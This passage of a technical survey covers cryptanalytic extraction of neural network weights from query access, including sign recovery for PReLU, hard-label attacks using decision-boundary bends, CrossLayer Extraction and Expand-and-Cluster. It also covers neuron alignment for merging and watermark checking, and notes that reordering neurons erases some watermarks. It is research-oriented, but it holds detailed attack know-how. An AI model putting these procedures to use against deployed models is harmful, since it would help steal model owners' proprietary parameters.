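|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Same function | Usually a different function | Sign |
| Leaky ReLU, one fixed slope | Same function | Usually a different function | Sign |
| PReLU, a slope s for each neuron | Same function | Same function if s becomes 1/s | Slope and matching sign |
| tanh or sigmoid | Different function | Same function | Size |

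An attacker can use either sign for a tanh neuron, as explained earlier, but must recover the size of its weights, because tanh(cz) is not c·tanh(z). The attacks described here don't apply to tanh or sigmoid networks, which have no kinks to measure.

Let s be the slope of a Leaky ReLU or PReLU neuron for negative values. If all neurons share a fixed slope, a wrong sign changes the neuron's output by −(1 + s)u, slightly more than for ReLU. If each neuron has its own slope, the identity

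PReLU(u; s) = −s · PReLU(−u; 1/s)

holds for every u and any positive s. With s = 0.25, the left side is 2 at u = 2, and the right side is −0.25 · (−8) = 2. A neuron with slope 0.25 therefore has an equivalent version with the opposite sign and slope 4. In their 2025 attack on PReLU networks, Chen and colleagues assume that all slopes lie between 0 and 1, which rules out one of the two versions.

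Looking for an inactive neuron no longer works with PReLU, because the output responds on both sides. Voting becomes less reliable, since the negative side also passes on a fraction s of any change in the target neuron's input. In a PReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, voting gave 14 wrong signs in the first layer and 28 in the second. In two other networks, increasing the number of critical points from 200 to 2,000 and then 4,000 corrected none of the errors.

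Chen and colleagues instead measure the neuron's effect on both sides of its boundary, which gives both the sign and the slope. If the effects are 2 and 0.5, the side with the larger effect is the positive one, and the slope is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

Their more accurate version treats each neuron as two, one that passes on positive values and another that passes on negative ones. If the original outgoing weight is a, the two have outgoing weights a and sa. The attacker recovers both weights while extracting the next layer and compares their sizes. This method found every sign in the eight networks on which Chen and colleagues compared it with voting.

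They also ran the complete attack on five PReLU networks trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, with 196 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 to 20 neurons. The attack needed about 510,000 to 670,000 queries per network, and the largest weight error in each ranged from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

### Does Leaky ReLU make deep layers easier to extract?

An inactive ReLU neuron passes on no change, which can remove directions that the attacker needs in deeper layers. Biswas and colleagues prove that the Leaky ReLU activation step by itself removes no directions, because an inactive neuron still passes on a small share of any change. However, repeated small slopes can make the equations more sensitive to errors.

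In 2026, they compared ReLU and Leaky ReLU using an attack designed for targets that return only labels. Their largest network trained on artificial data had four hidden layers of 64 neurons. Over eight runs, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. On their smallest network, which had eight neurons per layer, the attack recovered more neurons in the deepest layer with ReLU, an average of 4.9 compared with 3.3 for Leaky ReLU.

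The zero may have occurred because two neurons in the ReLU network's third hidden layer were inactive on every one of more than 200,000 test inputs. If a neuron is inactive at every measured point, its outgoing weights can take any value, and the ReLU version of the attack rejects results that are not unique. Biswas and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but not proven.

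The experiment used information that a real attacker would lack, including the target's gradients, hidden values and true earlier layers. The Leaky ReLU version also accepted a recovered neuron if its weights were close enough to the true ones, while the ReLU version used a numerical test. The difference between 51 to 57 neurons and none therefore comes partly from these different rules for counting a success.

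These figures cover weight directions but not signs. In single runs on the largest network, about half of the recovered neurons had the right sign with either activation, which is no better than guessing. The finished copies still predicted the same class as the target on all 5,000 evaluation inputs, because Biswas and colleagues fitted the output layer to the target's labels and trained the remaining parameters.

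## Extraction when only the predicted label is visible

Many classifiers return only the predicted class, which is known as the hard-label setting. The attacker can't measure slopes, because moving the input slightly almost never changes the label, even when the input crosses a neuron's boundary. The label changes only at the decision boundary, where the two highest raw outputs are equal, so the attacker has to reconstruct the network from the shape of this boundary.

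### What the labels leave open

Suppose the example network labels each input "cat" or "dog". The raw output for "cat" is the network's original output, 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden values, and the raw output for "dog" is always 10. On the input (2, 1), the raw outputs are 14 and 10, so the label is "cat".

Two changes to the output layer leave every predicted label the same. The first adds the same weights and bias to every class. For example, adding h₁ to both outputs changes them from 14 and 10 to 18 and 14. The second multiplies all the raw outputs by the same positive number, such as tripling them to 42 and 30. The multiplier must be the same for every class, because doubling only the output for "dog" would change the label here.

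The first change also leaves the class probabilities the same, but the second does not. In the example, "cat" has a probability of about 98.2% before the outputs are tripled and more than 99.999% afterwards. A copy extracted from labels can therefore predict every class correctly and still give the wrong probabilities.

With two classes, the predicted label depends only on the difference f = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10, and the labels determine f at best up to a positive factor.

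### Measuring the decision boundary

To find a point on the boundary, the attacker takes one input with each label and repeatedly halves the distance between them. About 40 queries reduce that distance to 10⁻¹² of its original value.

The attacker then measures the boundary's direction, starting from the example's boundary point (1.8, 0). If the attacker raises x₁ by 0.3, the label becomes "cat", and it changes back when x₂ falls to −0.5. The two steps have equal and opposite effects on f, so its slopes along x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 5 to 3. The labels also show on which side f is positive, so only a positive factor remains unknown.

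The boundary has three straight pieces. The last column scales each measured direction so that its first entry is 1.

| Active neurons | Piece of the boundary | A point on it | True slopes of f | Measured direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 | (−1, 3) | (2, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Both | 5x₁ + 3x₂ = 9 | (1.8, 0) | (5, 3) | (1, 0.6) |
| Second only | 3x₁ − x₂ = 9 | (2, −3) | (3, −1) | (1, −1/3) |

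An attacker who sees numerical outputs can subtract (3, −1) from (5, 3) to get (2, 4), which is a multiple of the first neuron's incoming weights. An attacker who sees only labels has to subtract the measured directions instead, which gives (0, 14/15). This is not a multiple of those weights, so the method from the earlier sections fails.

### Finding places where one neuron acts alone

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents the first attack that can in theory recover a functionally equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. It handles only two-class classifiers with a single raw output, whose sign decides the label. The attack looks for parts of the decision boundary where a single neuron in a layer is active, instead of subtracting slopes.

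In the table, the first and last rows are such places. They give the two neurons' incoming weights as (1, 2) and (1, −1/3). The middle row then determines the outgoing weights v₁ and v₂:

v₁(1, 2) + v₂(1, −1/3) = (1, 0.6),

so v₁ = 0.4 and v₂ = 0.6. The copy's output must also be zero at all three points in the table. This gives three equations for the three biases, which come out as 0 and 1/3 for the hidden neurons and −2 for the output.

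The second neuron's true weights are (3, −1) and its bias is 1, and the copy has all three numbers divided by 3. On the input (2, 1), the copy's hidden values are 4 and 2, and its output is 0.4·4 + 0.6·2 − 2 = 0.8, while the true value of f is 4. The copy's output is one fifth of f on every input, so the labels always agree.

Chen and colleagues derive these factors for networks of any depth. Let cⱼ be the size of neuron j's slope along the first input when every neuron in the preceding layers is active. The attack needs this slope to be non-zero, or has to use another input instead. For neuron j and a neuron k in the layer before it,

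recovered weight = true weight × cₖ/cⱼ and recovered bias = true bias/cⱼ.

The first layer has no earlier neurons, so the attack divides the weights only by cⱼ. In later layers, cₖ cancels as it does with numerical outputs, so neuron j's value is its true value divided by cⱼ.

In the example, the two hidden neurons have the constants 1 and 3. The second-layer neuron from earlier, which computes h₁ + h₂ − 10, has the constant 1 + 3 = 4, so its recovered weights are 1/4 and 3/4 and its recovered bias is −2.5. On the input (1, 0), its true value is 1 + 4 − 10 = −5, and the copy computes 1/4 + (3/4)(4/3) − 2.5 = −1.25, a quarter of the true value. Later layers cancel every constant except the output layer's, which here is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5.

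### The activation patterns this requires

For each hidden neuron, the attacker needs a point on the decision boundary where that neuron is the only active one in its layer and every neuron in the preceding layer is active. To recover the output weights, the attacker needs one more boundary point, where the whole last hidden layer is active. A network with n hidden neurons therefore requires n + 1 specific activation patterns. The network must also have at least as many inputs as there are neurons in any hidden layer, or the equations for the next layer's weights have no unique solution.

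The required points may not exist. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron that is active alone has to cancel the output bias by itself, so every outgoing weight must have the opposite sign to that bias. If the second neuron's outgoing weight were −1 instead of 1, f would be below −10 wherever only that neuron is active, and the decision boundary would never pass through that region. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some networks lack the necessary patterns. When the patterns exist, the signs are easier to find, because by the same argument all neurons in a layer must affect the output in the same direction, and one guess per layer is enough.

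The larger problem is that the attacker can't see which neurons are active at a given point. The attack tries every way of assigning activation patterns to the collected points and discards the resulting copies that disagree with the other measurements. For n hidden neurons in k layers, the work grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k). With one hidden layer, that means solving about 8 million systems of equations for four neurons and about 3 × 10³⁴ for ten.

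The experiments therefore used at most four hidden neurons, although some networks had many inputs. The largest had 25,120 inputs and about 100,000 parameters. With about 107 million queries, the attack recovered every parameter to within about 10⁻⁷, once the recovered neurons were matched to the originals in order and scale. In a network with 2,048 inputs and four neurons, reducing the search tolerance for the boundary from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ made the largest parameter error about 160 times smaller and required only 14% more queries.

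### Using the bends instead

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues avoid guessing activation patterns and allow any number of classes. They follow the decision boundary until it bends. A bend, which they call a dual point, is a critical point of some neuron that also lies on the decision boundary.

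At each dual point, the attacker measures the boundary's direction on both sides, which gives each slope only up to an unknown scale. The true slopes differ by a multiple of the neuron's incoming weights, but many differences are possible because the scales are unknown. A second dual point of the same neuron narrows down the possible differences.

Suppose a first-layer neuron has three inputs and incoming weights (1, 2, 3). At one dual point, the measured directions are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 4). Subtracting the first direction from the second once gives (1, 2, 3), but subtracting it twice gives (1, 2, 2), so any row of the form (1, 2, t) is possible. At another dual point, the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 3), which allow any row of the form (s, 2, 3), so only (1, 2, 3) fits both points.

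With four or more inputs, the families of two different first-layer neurons usually share no row. The attacker can therefore use the same calculation to test whether two dual points belong to one neuron. In deeper layers, the attacker first uses the extracted layers to convert the measurements into hidden values, then combines several of the converted measurements to fill in weights from inactive neurons.

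Carlini and colleagues group dual points only if every pair in the group matches, so a single false link doesn't merge two neurons. The 2020 attack used a looser rule, under which a chain of links was enough to put two measurements in the same group.

To find a neuron's sign, the attack starts at a dual point and walks along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches on or off. The switch usually happens sooner on the original neuron's active side, because that neuron's output also changes there and affects later layers. The attack repeats the test at 100 to 1,000 dual points per neuron and takes a majority vote.

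### The 832-neuron experiment

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a fourth of 64, and 10 classes. The network has 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the weights, usually to at least 18 bits, and found every sign, although 13 neurons needed a second round of voting. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and they estimate about 8.5 hours for the signs.

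These figures cover only part of an attack from labels. The experiment assumed that all earlier layers had been extracted perfectly, and it calculated the boundary's directions from the target's weights instead of measuring them. The running time also leaves out the pairwise comparison of about a million dual points, which would have taken weeks without further optimisation.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports that an updated version of the work includes a complete attack that uses only labels. The attack targets an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, where the weight vectors within each layer are orthogonal. Because of this orthogonality, if all earlier neurons are active, the walk on a neuron's inactive side has no effect on later layers, which makes the sign much easier to find than in a trained network.

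### Neurons that almost never switch

The claim of polynomial running time assumes that the attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption fails in deep networks. A neuron that is active on almost all inputs, or on almost none, rarely switches and so rarely produces a bend.

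The experiments used networks with 20 layers, most of them 256 neurons wide, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The smallest probability that any neuron in a layer was active on a random input fell roughly exponentially with depth, as did the smallest probability that any neuron was inactive. In a search that collected a million dual points, the number found for each neuron was roughly proportional to its chance of being active on one of two random inputs and inactive on the other. The number of queries needed to find the neurons that switch least often therefore grows exponentially with depth. These experiments covered particular networks and do not prove that every deep network has such neurons.

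The copy can omit dead neurons but not persistent ones, which are always active and keep passing values to the next layer. If a persistent neuron is missing, the copy's hidden values are wrong, which affects the extraction of every later layer.

Under simplified assumptions about random weights, Ito and colleagues show that one missing persistent neuron can turn a later neuron's recovered weight vector by an angle whose sine is at most √(2/d), where d is the width of the layers. The bound is about 5 degrees at width 256 and 14 degrees at width 32. More measurements don't remove the error, because they all use the same incomplete copy. In a trained network of width 256, when the copy of the 15th layer was complete, three dual points per neuron were enough to make the error in the 16th layer nearly zero. When the copy lacked one persistent neuron in the 15th layer, a clear error remained even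 with 40 dual points.

### Recovering a neuron through the next layer

Ito and colleagues propose CrossLayer Extraction for this case. A persistent neuron's weights combine linearly with those of the next layer, so the attacker can recover the combination from the next layer's boundaries, which are easier to find.

Suppose a layer receives y₁ and y₂, which are never negative, and has two neurons:

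a = ReLU(y₁ − y₂) and p = ReLU(y₁ + y₂ + 5).

The second neuron is always active, so its output p is y₁ + y₂ + 5. A neuron in the next layer computes 3a + 2p − 20, which equals 3a + 2y₁ + 2y₂ − 10. The attacker knows a, y₁ and y₂ from the layers recovered so far, and solves for their weights, 3, 2 and 2. The weights on y₁ and y₂ are a multiple of the missing neuron's incoming weights, (1, 1). The copy can therefore use y₁ + y₂ without a ReLU, and the missing neuron's bias becomes part of the next layer's bias.

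The attacker needs measurements both from places where a is active and from places where it is not. If a is active, then a = y₁ − y₂, and the next neuron's value depends only on 5y₁ − y₂. The attacker can't tell from that combination alone how much of it came through a. In tests on a trained network of width 256, comparing two dual points at a time detected 29% of the false matches, while comparing four detected all of them. For a network of width 64, comparing four detected 95.2%.

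If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only the span of their weight vectors, because of the mixing ambiguity described earlier for neurons that are always active. In one test with four unrecoverable neurons, the measurements contained two independent combinations, so two of the neurons were persistent and the other two were dead.

The copy can be wrong on the rare inputs that switch off a neuron assumed to be persistent. CrossLayer Extraction therefore gives up exact equivalence to avoid an exponential search. Ito and colleagues also assume that the dual points contain no measurement error.

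### Signs from measurements already collected

In September 2026, the same three researchers presented a complete attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The attack finds the signs without new queries. On a neuron's active side, the slope of the decision boundary includes a multiple of the neuron's weights, so the boundary's direction tends to be closer to the signature or its negative there than on the inactive side.

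In the example with weights (1, 2, 3), the directions at the first dual point have cosines of about 0.80 and 0.99 with the signature. At the second, the cosines are about 0.27 and 0.97. In both cases the larger cosine is on the active side, and knowing the active side determines the sign. A single comparison can fail if the neuron's contribution partly cancels the other neurons' contributions, so the attack combines about 50 dual points.

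Trained neurons often have similar weights, which makes the cosines large on both sides. The method therefore discounts directions that many other neurons in the layer share. It can do this before determining the signs of the weight vectors, because it uses only products of each vector with itself, which don't change when the vector is negated.

On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method correctly identified 506 of the 510 signs tested in the second to fifth layers. Walking along the boundary from the same 50 dual points per neuron identified 337, although that method normally uses more points. Both tests assumed that the signatures and earlier layers were known exactly. A further check corrected the remaining four signs by using the fact that the slope on a neuron's inactive side must be a combination of the other active neurons' weights.

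### False neurons and missing weights

As with numerical outputs, neurons in later layers can produce false candidates for neurons in the layer under attack. Only the decision boundary is visible, so the attacker can't follow a candidate neuron's whole boundary to see whether it bends. The attack instead predicts where the candidate's boundary should cross the decision boundary in other regions and checks for a bend there. If there is none, it rejects the candidate.

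When only labels are visible, an attacker can also mistake a piece of the decision boundary for a neuron's boundary. In the cat and dog example, the decision boundary bends at (18/7, −9/7), where the first neuron switches, and at (3/7, 16/7), where the second does. An attacker who assigned both bends to one neuron would draw the line 5x₁ + 3x₂ = 9 through them, which is actually the middle piece of the decision boundary. In deeper layers, many dual points can lie on one such piece. The attack compares each candidate neuron's weights with the boundary directions measured at all of its dual points, and rejects the candidate if its weights are nearly parallel to one of those directions at more than 99% of the points.

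The attack also has to fill in missing weights. If a weight is reachable but hard to find, the attack follows the neuron's boundary along the decision boundary towards a region where the preceding neuron is active. It recovers unreachable weights from the next layer using CrossLayer Extraction.

### Complete extraction from labels

The experiments used four networks with 784 inputs, 10 classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every hidden neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs.

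| Training data | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

After the neurons were matched and every weight vector was scaled to length one, the largest distance between a recovered hidden weight vector and the true one was about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The network with the lowest agreement had no missing neurons, so something else, possibly rounding, must have caused its errors. Agreement was measured on 100,000 random inputs, not on images of digits or clothes.

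None of the four networks had a persistent neuron, so the experiments don't show whether the attack can deal with the problem that Ito and colleagues found in 20-layer networks.

The attack also needs far more queries than one that sees numerical outputs. The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters each, so the attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter. The 2020 attack needed about 30 per weight for a wider network with one hidden layer. Almost all the queries go into collecting dual points. Each dual point takes about 265,000 queries because the attacker must measure two boundary directions with 784 entries each, and every entry requires its own search for the point where the label changes.

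## Matching the neurons of a copy to those of a reference network

To calculate the weight errors in the preceding sections, researchers first had to match each extracted neuron with the right neuron in the target, which they could do because they already had the target's true weights. Others face the same task with a different reference network. An owner may want to know whether a suspicious model is a copy of their own, and an attacker may have the public checkpoint that the target's developer started from. In each case, two complete sets of weights have to be put in the same coordinates.

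### How the 2020 attack measured its errors

Carlini and colleagues aligned their extracted networks with the targets one layer at a time. They paired the rows of the two weight matrices by greedy matching, which repeatedly takes the most similar pair among the unmatched rows. They then multiplied each extracted row and its bias by a positive number that brought the row to the scale of its partner, and divided the corresponding column of the next layer by the same number before aligning that layer.

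The rescaled copy of the example network has the rows (9, −3) with bias 3 and (0.5, 1) with bias 0, and its outgoing weights are 1/3 and 4. The first row matches (3, −1) when multiplied by 1/3, and the second matches (1, 2) when multiplied by 2. Multiplying each row and its bias by its factor, dividing the outgoing weights by the same factors to get 1 and 2, and swapping the two neurons restores the original network.

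Any difference that remains after alignment is an actual error. Carlini and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the copy's output error from the largest singular value of the remaining difference in each layer's weights and from the difference in biases.

However, the alignment failed for some networks whose outputs agreed to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on all but at most one in a billion inputs. Carlini and colleagues (2020) suspected that networks can be equivalent in ways other than reordering and rescaling. The hidden symmetries described earlier are examples, but the team didn't establish that these symmetries caused the failures.

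For such cases, the researchers used a method that needs no alignment. They described both networks as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent whether each ReLU is on or off. A solver can then find the largest difference between the two outputs to within 10⁻¹⁰. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so this works only for small networks.

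### Choosing all the pairs together

Greedy matching is usually reliable for a nearly exact copy, because each correct pair has almost perfect similarity. When the copy has larger errors, one wrong match early can force another later.

A better procedure has three steps:

1. Remove the scales by normalising each neuron, as in the canonical form described earlier.
2. Calculate the similarity of every neuron in one network to every neuron in the other, for example as the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors.
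3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

The last step is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of neurons.

Suppose a reference network has three neurons, A, B and C, with two inputs each. Their weight vectors point in the directions 0, 30 and 100 degrees. The matching neurons in the copy are 1, 2 and 3, but errors have moved them to −20, 12 and 95 degrees. The cosines are:

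| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.94 | 0.98 | −0.09 |
| Reference B | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Reference C | −0.50 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Greedy matching pairs C with 3 and then A with 2, which leaves B with 1. The total is 1.00 + 0.98 + 0.64 = 2.62, and two of the three pairs are wrong. Linear assignment pairs A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3, for a total of 2.89. This gives A a slightly worse match but B a much better one. Taking the best match for each reference neuron separately wouldn't give a valid order, since neuron 2 is the best match for both A and B.

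The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the pairing with the highest total cosine also has the smallest total squared distance. This makes it a sensible choice when the errors in different neurons are independent and about equally large, but if the errors are big enough, a wrong pairing can still have the highest total cosine. The cosines of weight vectors also don't include the biases, which need a separate check, as in SimBreak.

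### Why the layers depend on one another

The incoming weights of two neurons can be compared meaningfully only if they are listed in the same order, which depends on the order of the neurons in the previous layer. Suppose two neurons in a second hidden layer have incoming weights (5, 1) and (1, 4). A copy has the same two neurons in the same order, but its first-layer neurons are swapped, so the incoming weights become (1, 5) and (4, 1). Compared entry by entry, (5, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with its true partner, (1, 5), but 0.999 with the wrong neuron, (4, 1), so even an almost perfect similarity can be misleading.

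Matching layers in order from input to output avoids this problem, as long as every earlier layer is matched correctly. But comparing only incoming weights can miss differences between neurons, since two neurons with nearly the same incoming weights may have very different outgoing weights. Comparing outgoing weights requires the order of the next layer's neurons, which is not known yet.

One way to use both is to search for all the orders together. Let W_A(l) and W_B(l) be the weight matrices of layer l in the two networks, with the scales already removed and the biases left out for simplicity. The aim is to find permutation matrices P(l) that minimise

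Σ ‖W_A(l) − P(l) W_B(l) P(l−1)ᵀ‖²,

where the sum runs over all layers and the notation ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. This problem is NP-hard in general, so there is no known efficient way to solve it exactly. If the orders of the two neighbouring layers are held fixed, however, only two terms depend on P(l). Expanding the squares turns the search for P(l) into a linear assignment problem with the similarity matrix

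C(l) = W_A(l) P(l−1) W_B(l)ᵀ + W_A(l+1)ᵀ P(l+1) W_B(l+1).

The entry for neuron i in network A and neuron j in network B is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.

Weight matching, a method from Git Re-Basin (Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa, 2023), uses this fact. It visits the layers in random order, solves the assignment problem for each while holding the others fixed, and repeats (Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi, *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, 2026). No step can increase the total distance, but the procedure can stop at a pairing that is not the best one.

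In the example with swapped neurons, the wrong first-layer order makes the wrong second-layer order look right, which in turn makes the outgoing weights of the first-layer neurons appear to match. Only the first layer's incoming weights can correct both mistakes, and they may not be enough if they are noisy or too similar.

Horioka and colleagues try to avoid committing to such mistakes early. Their method goes through the layers from input to output and solves the same assignment problem, but at first it blends the solution with the similarity matrix, so one neuron can correspond partly to several others. Over three rounds, the method reduces the matrix's share from 100% to 50% and then to zero, which leaves a one-to-one pairing. It also reduces the differences between the matrix's singular values so that a few strong patterns don't determine the result. Ordinary weight matching then refines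 the order.

### Comparing outputs instead of weights

Activation matching sends the same inputs through both networks, records every neuron's outputs, and pairs neurons whose outputs vary in the same way. A neuron's output for a given input does not depend on how the earlier neurons are ordered, so each layer can be matched separately. Positive scaling does not change the cosine similarity or correlation between outputs, so either measure can match neurons whose outputs differ in scale.

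Matching neurons by their outputs requires inputs that make the neurons behave differently. Neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no bias give identical outputs whenever the two inputs are equal, so a test set containing only such inputs can't separate them. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) found a similar case in VGG-16, an image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10. The outputs of two neurons had a cosine similarity of 1, although their values before activation were less similar, because the activation function had removed the difference. The cosine similarity between their weight vectors was −0.02, so comparing weights separates them easily.

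### Exact copies and independently trained networks

A shuffled copy has a correct alignment, so researchers can count how many neurons a method puts back in place. Horioka and colleagues shuffled a small fully connected network and two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. Weight matching and their own method both restored every neuron, even in VGG11's layers of 4,096 neurons. On VGG11, weight matching took about 170 seconds when it processed the layers in random order and about 10 seconds when it went from input to output. OT4P, a 2024 method that adjusts the pairing gradually by gradient descent, took about 40 minutes and misplaced a fraction of a percent of the neurons.

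Independently trained networks have no such correct alignment, so researchers often judge an alignment by averaging the two networks' weights and testing whether the averaged network still works. Horioka and colleagues did this with neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene and can draw it from any angle. The table gives the quality of the averaged networks' images in decibels, where higher is better.

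| Alignment before averaging | What it compares | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2 |
| Weight matching, random layer order | Weights | 11.1 |
| Weight matching, input to output | Weights | 10.6 |
| Horioka and colleagues | Weights | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | Outputs | 16.2 |

All of these weight-based methods had restored a shuffled radiance field perfectly, so success on exact copies is weak evidence of how well a method handles independent networks. The best result came from activation matching, which needs camera positions and rays to produce the neurons' outputs. The new method's result also depends on the number of rounds. The quality was 12.9 with two rounds instead of three, and 13.5 with five. The figures are averages over eight scenes but come from only one pair of random starts.

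Two networks can be merged successfully even if their paired neurons do different things. When two networks' weights are added together, each network's weights also act on the other's hidden values, which interferes with both. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (November 2026) proposed ordering the neurons to minimize this interference, so that both networks can run side by side within one. Their method can choose the order from activations or from weights alone, and it handles each layer independently. It successfully merged a network trained on MNIST with one trained on Fashion-MNIST, a case in which weight matching struggles. But because the method pairs neurons that don't disturb each other, whatever their roles, an attacker could not use its ordering to join layers from two copies of the same network.

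With three or more networks, pairwise alignments can be inconsistent. Following a neuron's matches from A to B, B to C and C back to A may lead to a different neuron in A. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents C²M³, an algorithm that avoids this by aligning every network to one shared space. Any two networks can then be compared consistently through that space, and none of them has to serve as the reference. Exact copies of a network with no duplicated neurons don't need this step, because correct pairwise matches between them always agree.

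### Rebuilding a network from several trained imitations

Alignment can also be used to extract a network. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) train several networks, called students, to imitate the target, and look for neurons that all the students have in common. Unlike the attacks that measure kinks, this method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, and it doesn't require the attacker to know how many neurons each layer has.

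Training a single student of the same size as the target often fails. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 such students on the outputs of a target with four inputs and four hidden neurons, and all 20 got stuck at solutions that didn't reproduce the target. Wider students have many more ways to represent the same function, so training is much more likely to find one.

A student network that is wider than the target but reproduces it perfectly can contain only a few kinds of neurons. It must include at least one copy of each target neuron. The others may be duplicates, cancel one another out, or contribute only a constant or a linear term. The parameters of neurons that cancel out are mostly arbitrary, so they differ from student to student, whereas copies of the target's neurons recur across students.

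Suppose two students with four hidden neurons each have learned the example network perfectly:

| Student | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (2, 4) | 0.75 |
| 1 | (3, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −5) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 4 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (6, −2) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 |

In the first student, two neurons together reproduce the target's first neuron. They contribute 0.5 + 0.75 · 2 = 2 times its value, as required. In the second student, two neurons reproduce the target's second neuron in the same way. The directions (1, 2) and (3, −1) appear in both students, while (1, −5) and (−2, 1) appear only once each. Keeping only the directions found in both gives the target's two neurons.

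In practice, students never reach exactly zero error, so the recurring neurons are only approximately equal. Expand-and-Cluster deals with this in four steps:

1. The attacker trains students of increasing width for a short time until the error becomes almost zero. In most of the experiments, the students were about four times as wide as the target.
2. The attacker trains several students of this width, typically ten or more, to reproduce the target's numerical outputs as closely as possible.
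3. The attacker collects the first-layer weight vectors of all students and groups similar ones. Groups that are too small, or whose members point in different directions, are discarded. Each remaining group becomes one neuron, with the weights taken from its most accurate student.
4. After rebuilding every layer, the attacker trains the complete network a little further.

For networks with several hidden layers, the attacker repeats the second and third steps for each layer, keeping the rebuilt layers frozen. Martinelli and colleagues found that the later layers of a student resemble the target's only when the error is extremely low, so a single round of training isn't enough.

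For ReLU and similar functions, the groups don't determine the signs of the neurons, because a student's other neurons can compensate for a wrong sign. The attacker therefore picks a sign for each group and fits an additional linear term to correct for any wrong choices. The rebuilt network can compute the right function, but some of its neurons may have the opposite sign from the target's.

Martinelli and colleagues first tested the method on 150 small artificial networks designed to be hard to imitate. With students four times as wide as the target, it recovered 118 of the networks to within rounding error and found the right number of neurons in all but seven of those.

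They then tested 15 image classifiers with one hidden layer, some of which are shown in the table. The fourth column gives the number of recovered neurons divided by the true number, and the last gives the angle corresponding to the average cosine distance between recovered and true weight vectors.

| Training data | Activation | True neurons | Size ratio | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.9° |
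| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 1.7° |
| Fashion-MNIST | sigmoid | 64 | 1.17 | 6.7° |
| Fashion-MNIST | softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR-10 | sigmoid | 64 | 1.06 | 4.2° |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 4.0° |

Five of the 15 recovered networks had over 10% too many neurons, and one was nearly twice its true size, although the paper's summary gives an excess of less than 10% for the recovered layers. The weights are also far less precise than those from the 2020 attack on ReLU networks, which had errors of around 10⁻⁹. An angle of several degrees is small enough to identify most neurons, but too large for methods that need accurate earlier layers.

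The method also recovered an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, using 50 student networks. The first two recovered layers had the right size, and the third had four extra neurons. The rebuilt network's error was about a thousand times smaller than that of similar-sized networks trained from random starts.

The method is easier to use in practice because the attacker can query the target with ordinary images instead of searching for special points. Images from Fashion-MNIST were about as useful for recovering an MNIST classifier as the digits it had been trained on. Martinelli and colleagues don't expect every kind of input to work, though, and they don't know how many queries are necessary. The target must return numerical scores, not just labels. Training large students to a very low error also takes a lot of computing time, which has so far limited the method to small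 networks.

### Recognising a copied model after its neurons are reordered

Some model owners hide a watermark in a network's weights so that they can later prove a copy is theirs, and they use alignment to read the watermark if the copy's neurons have been reordered. A typical scheme multiplies certain weights by a secret matrix and reads one bit of a message from the sign of each result. If the weights are (2, −1) and the secret row is (1, −1), the result is 3, which gives a 1. Swapping the two weights changes the result to −3, which gives a 0. A thief can therefore make the message unreadable by reordering the neurons, without affecting the model's performance.

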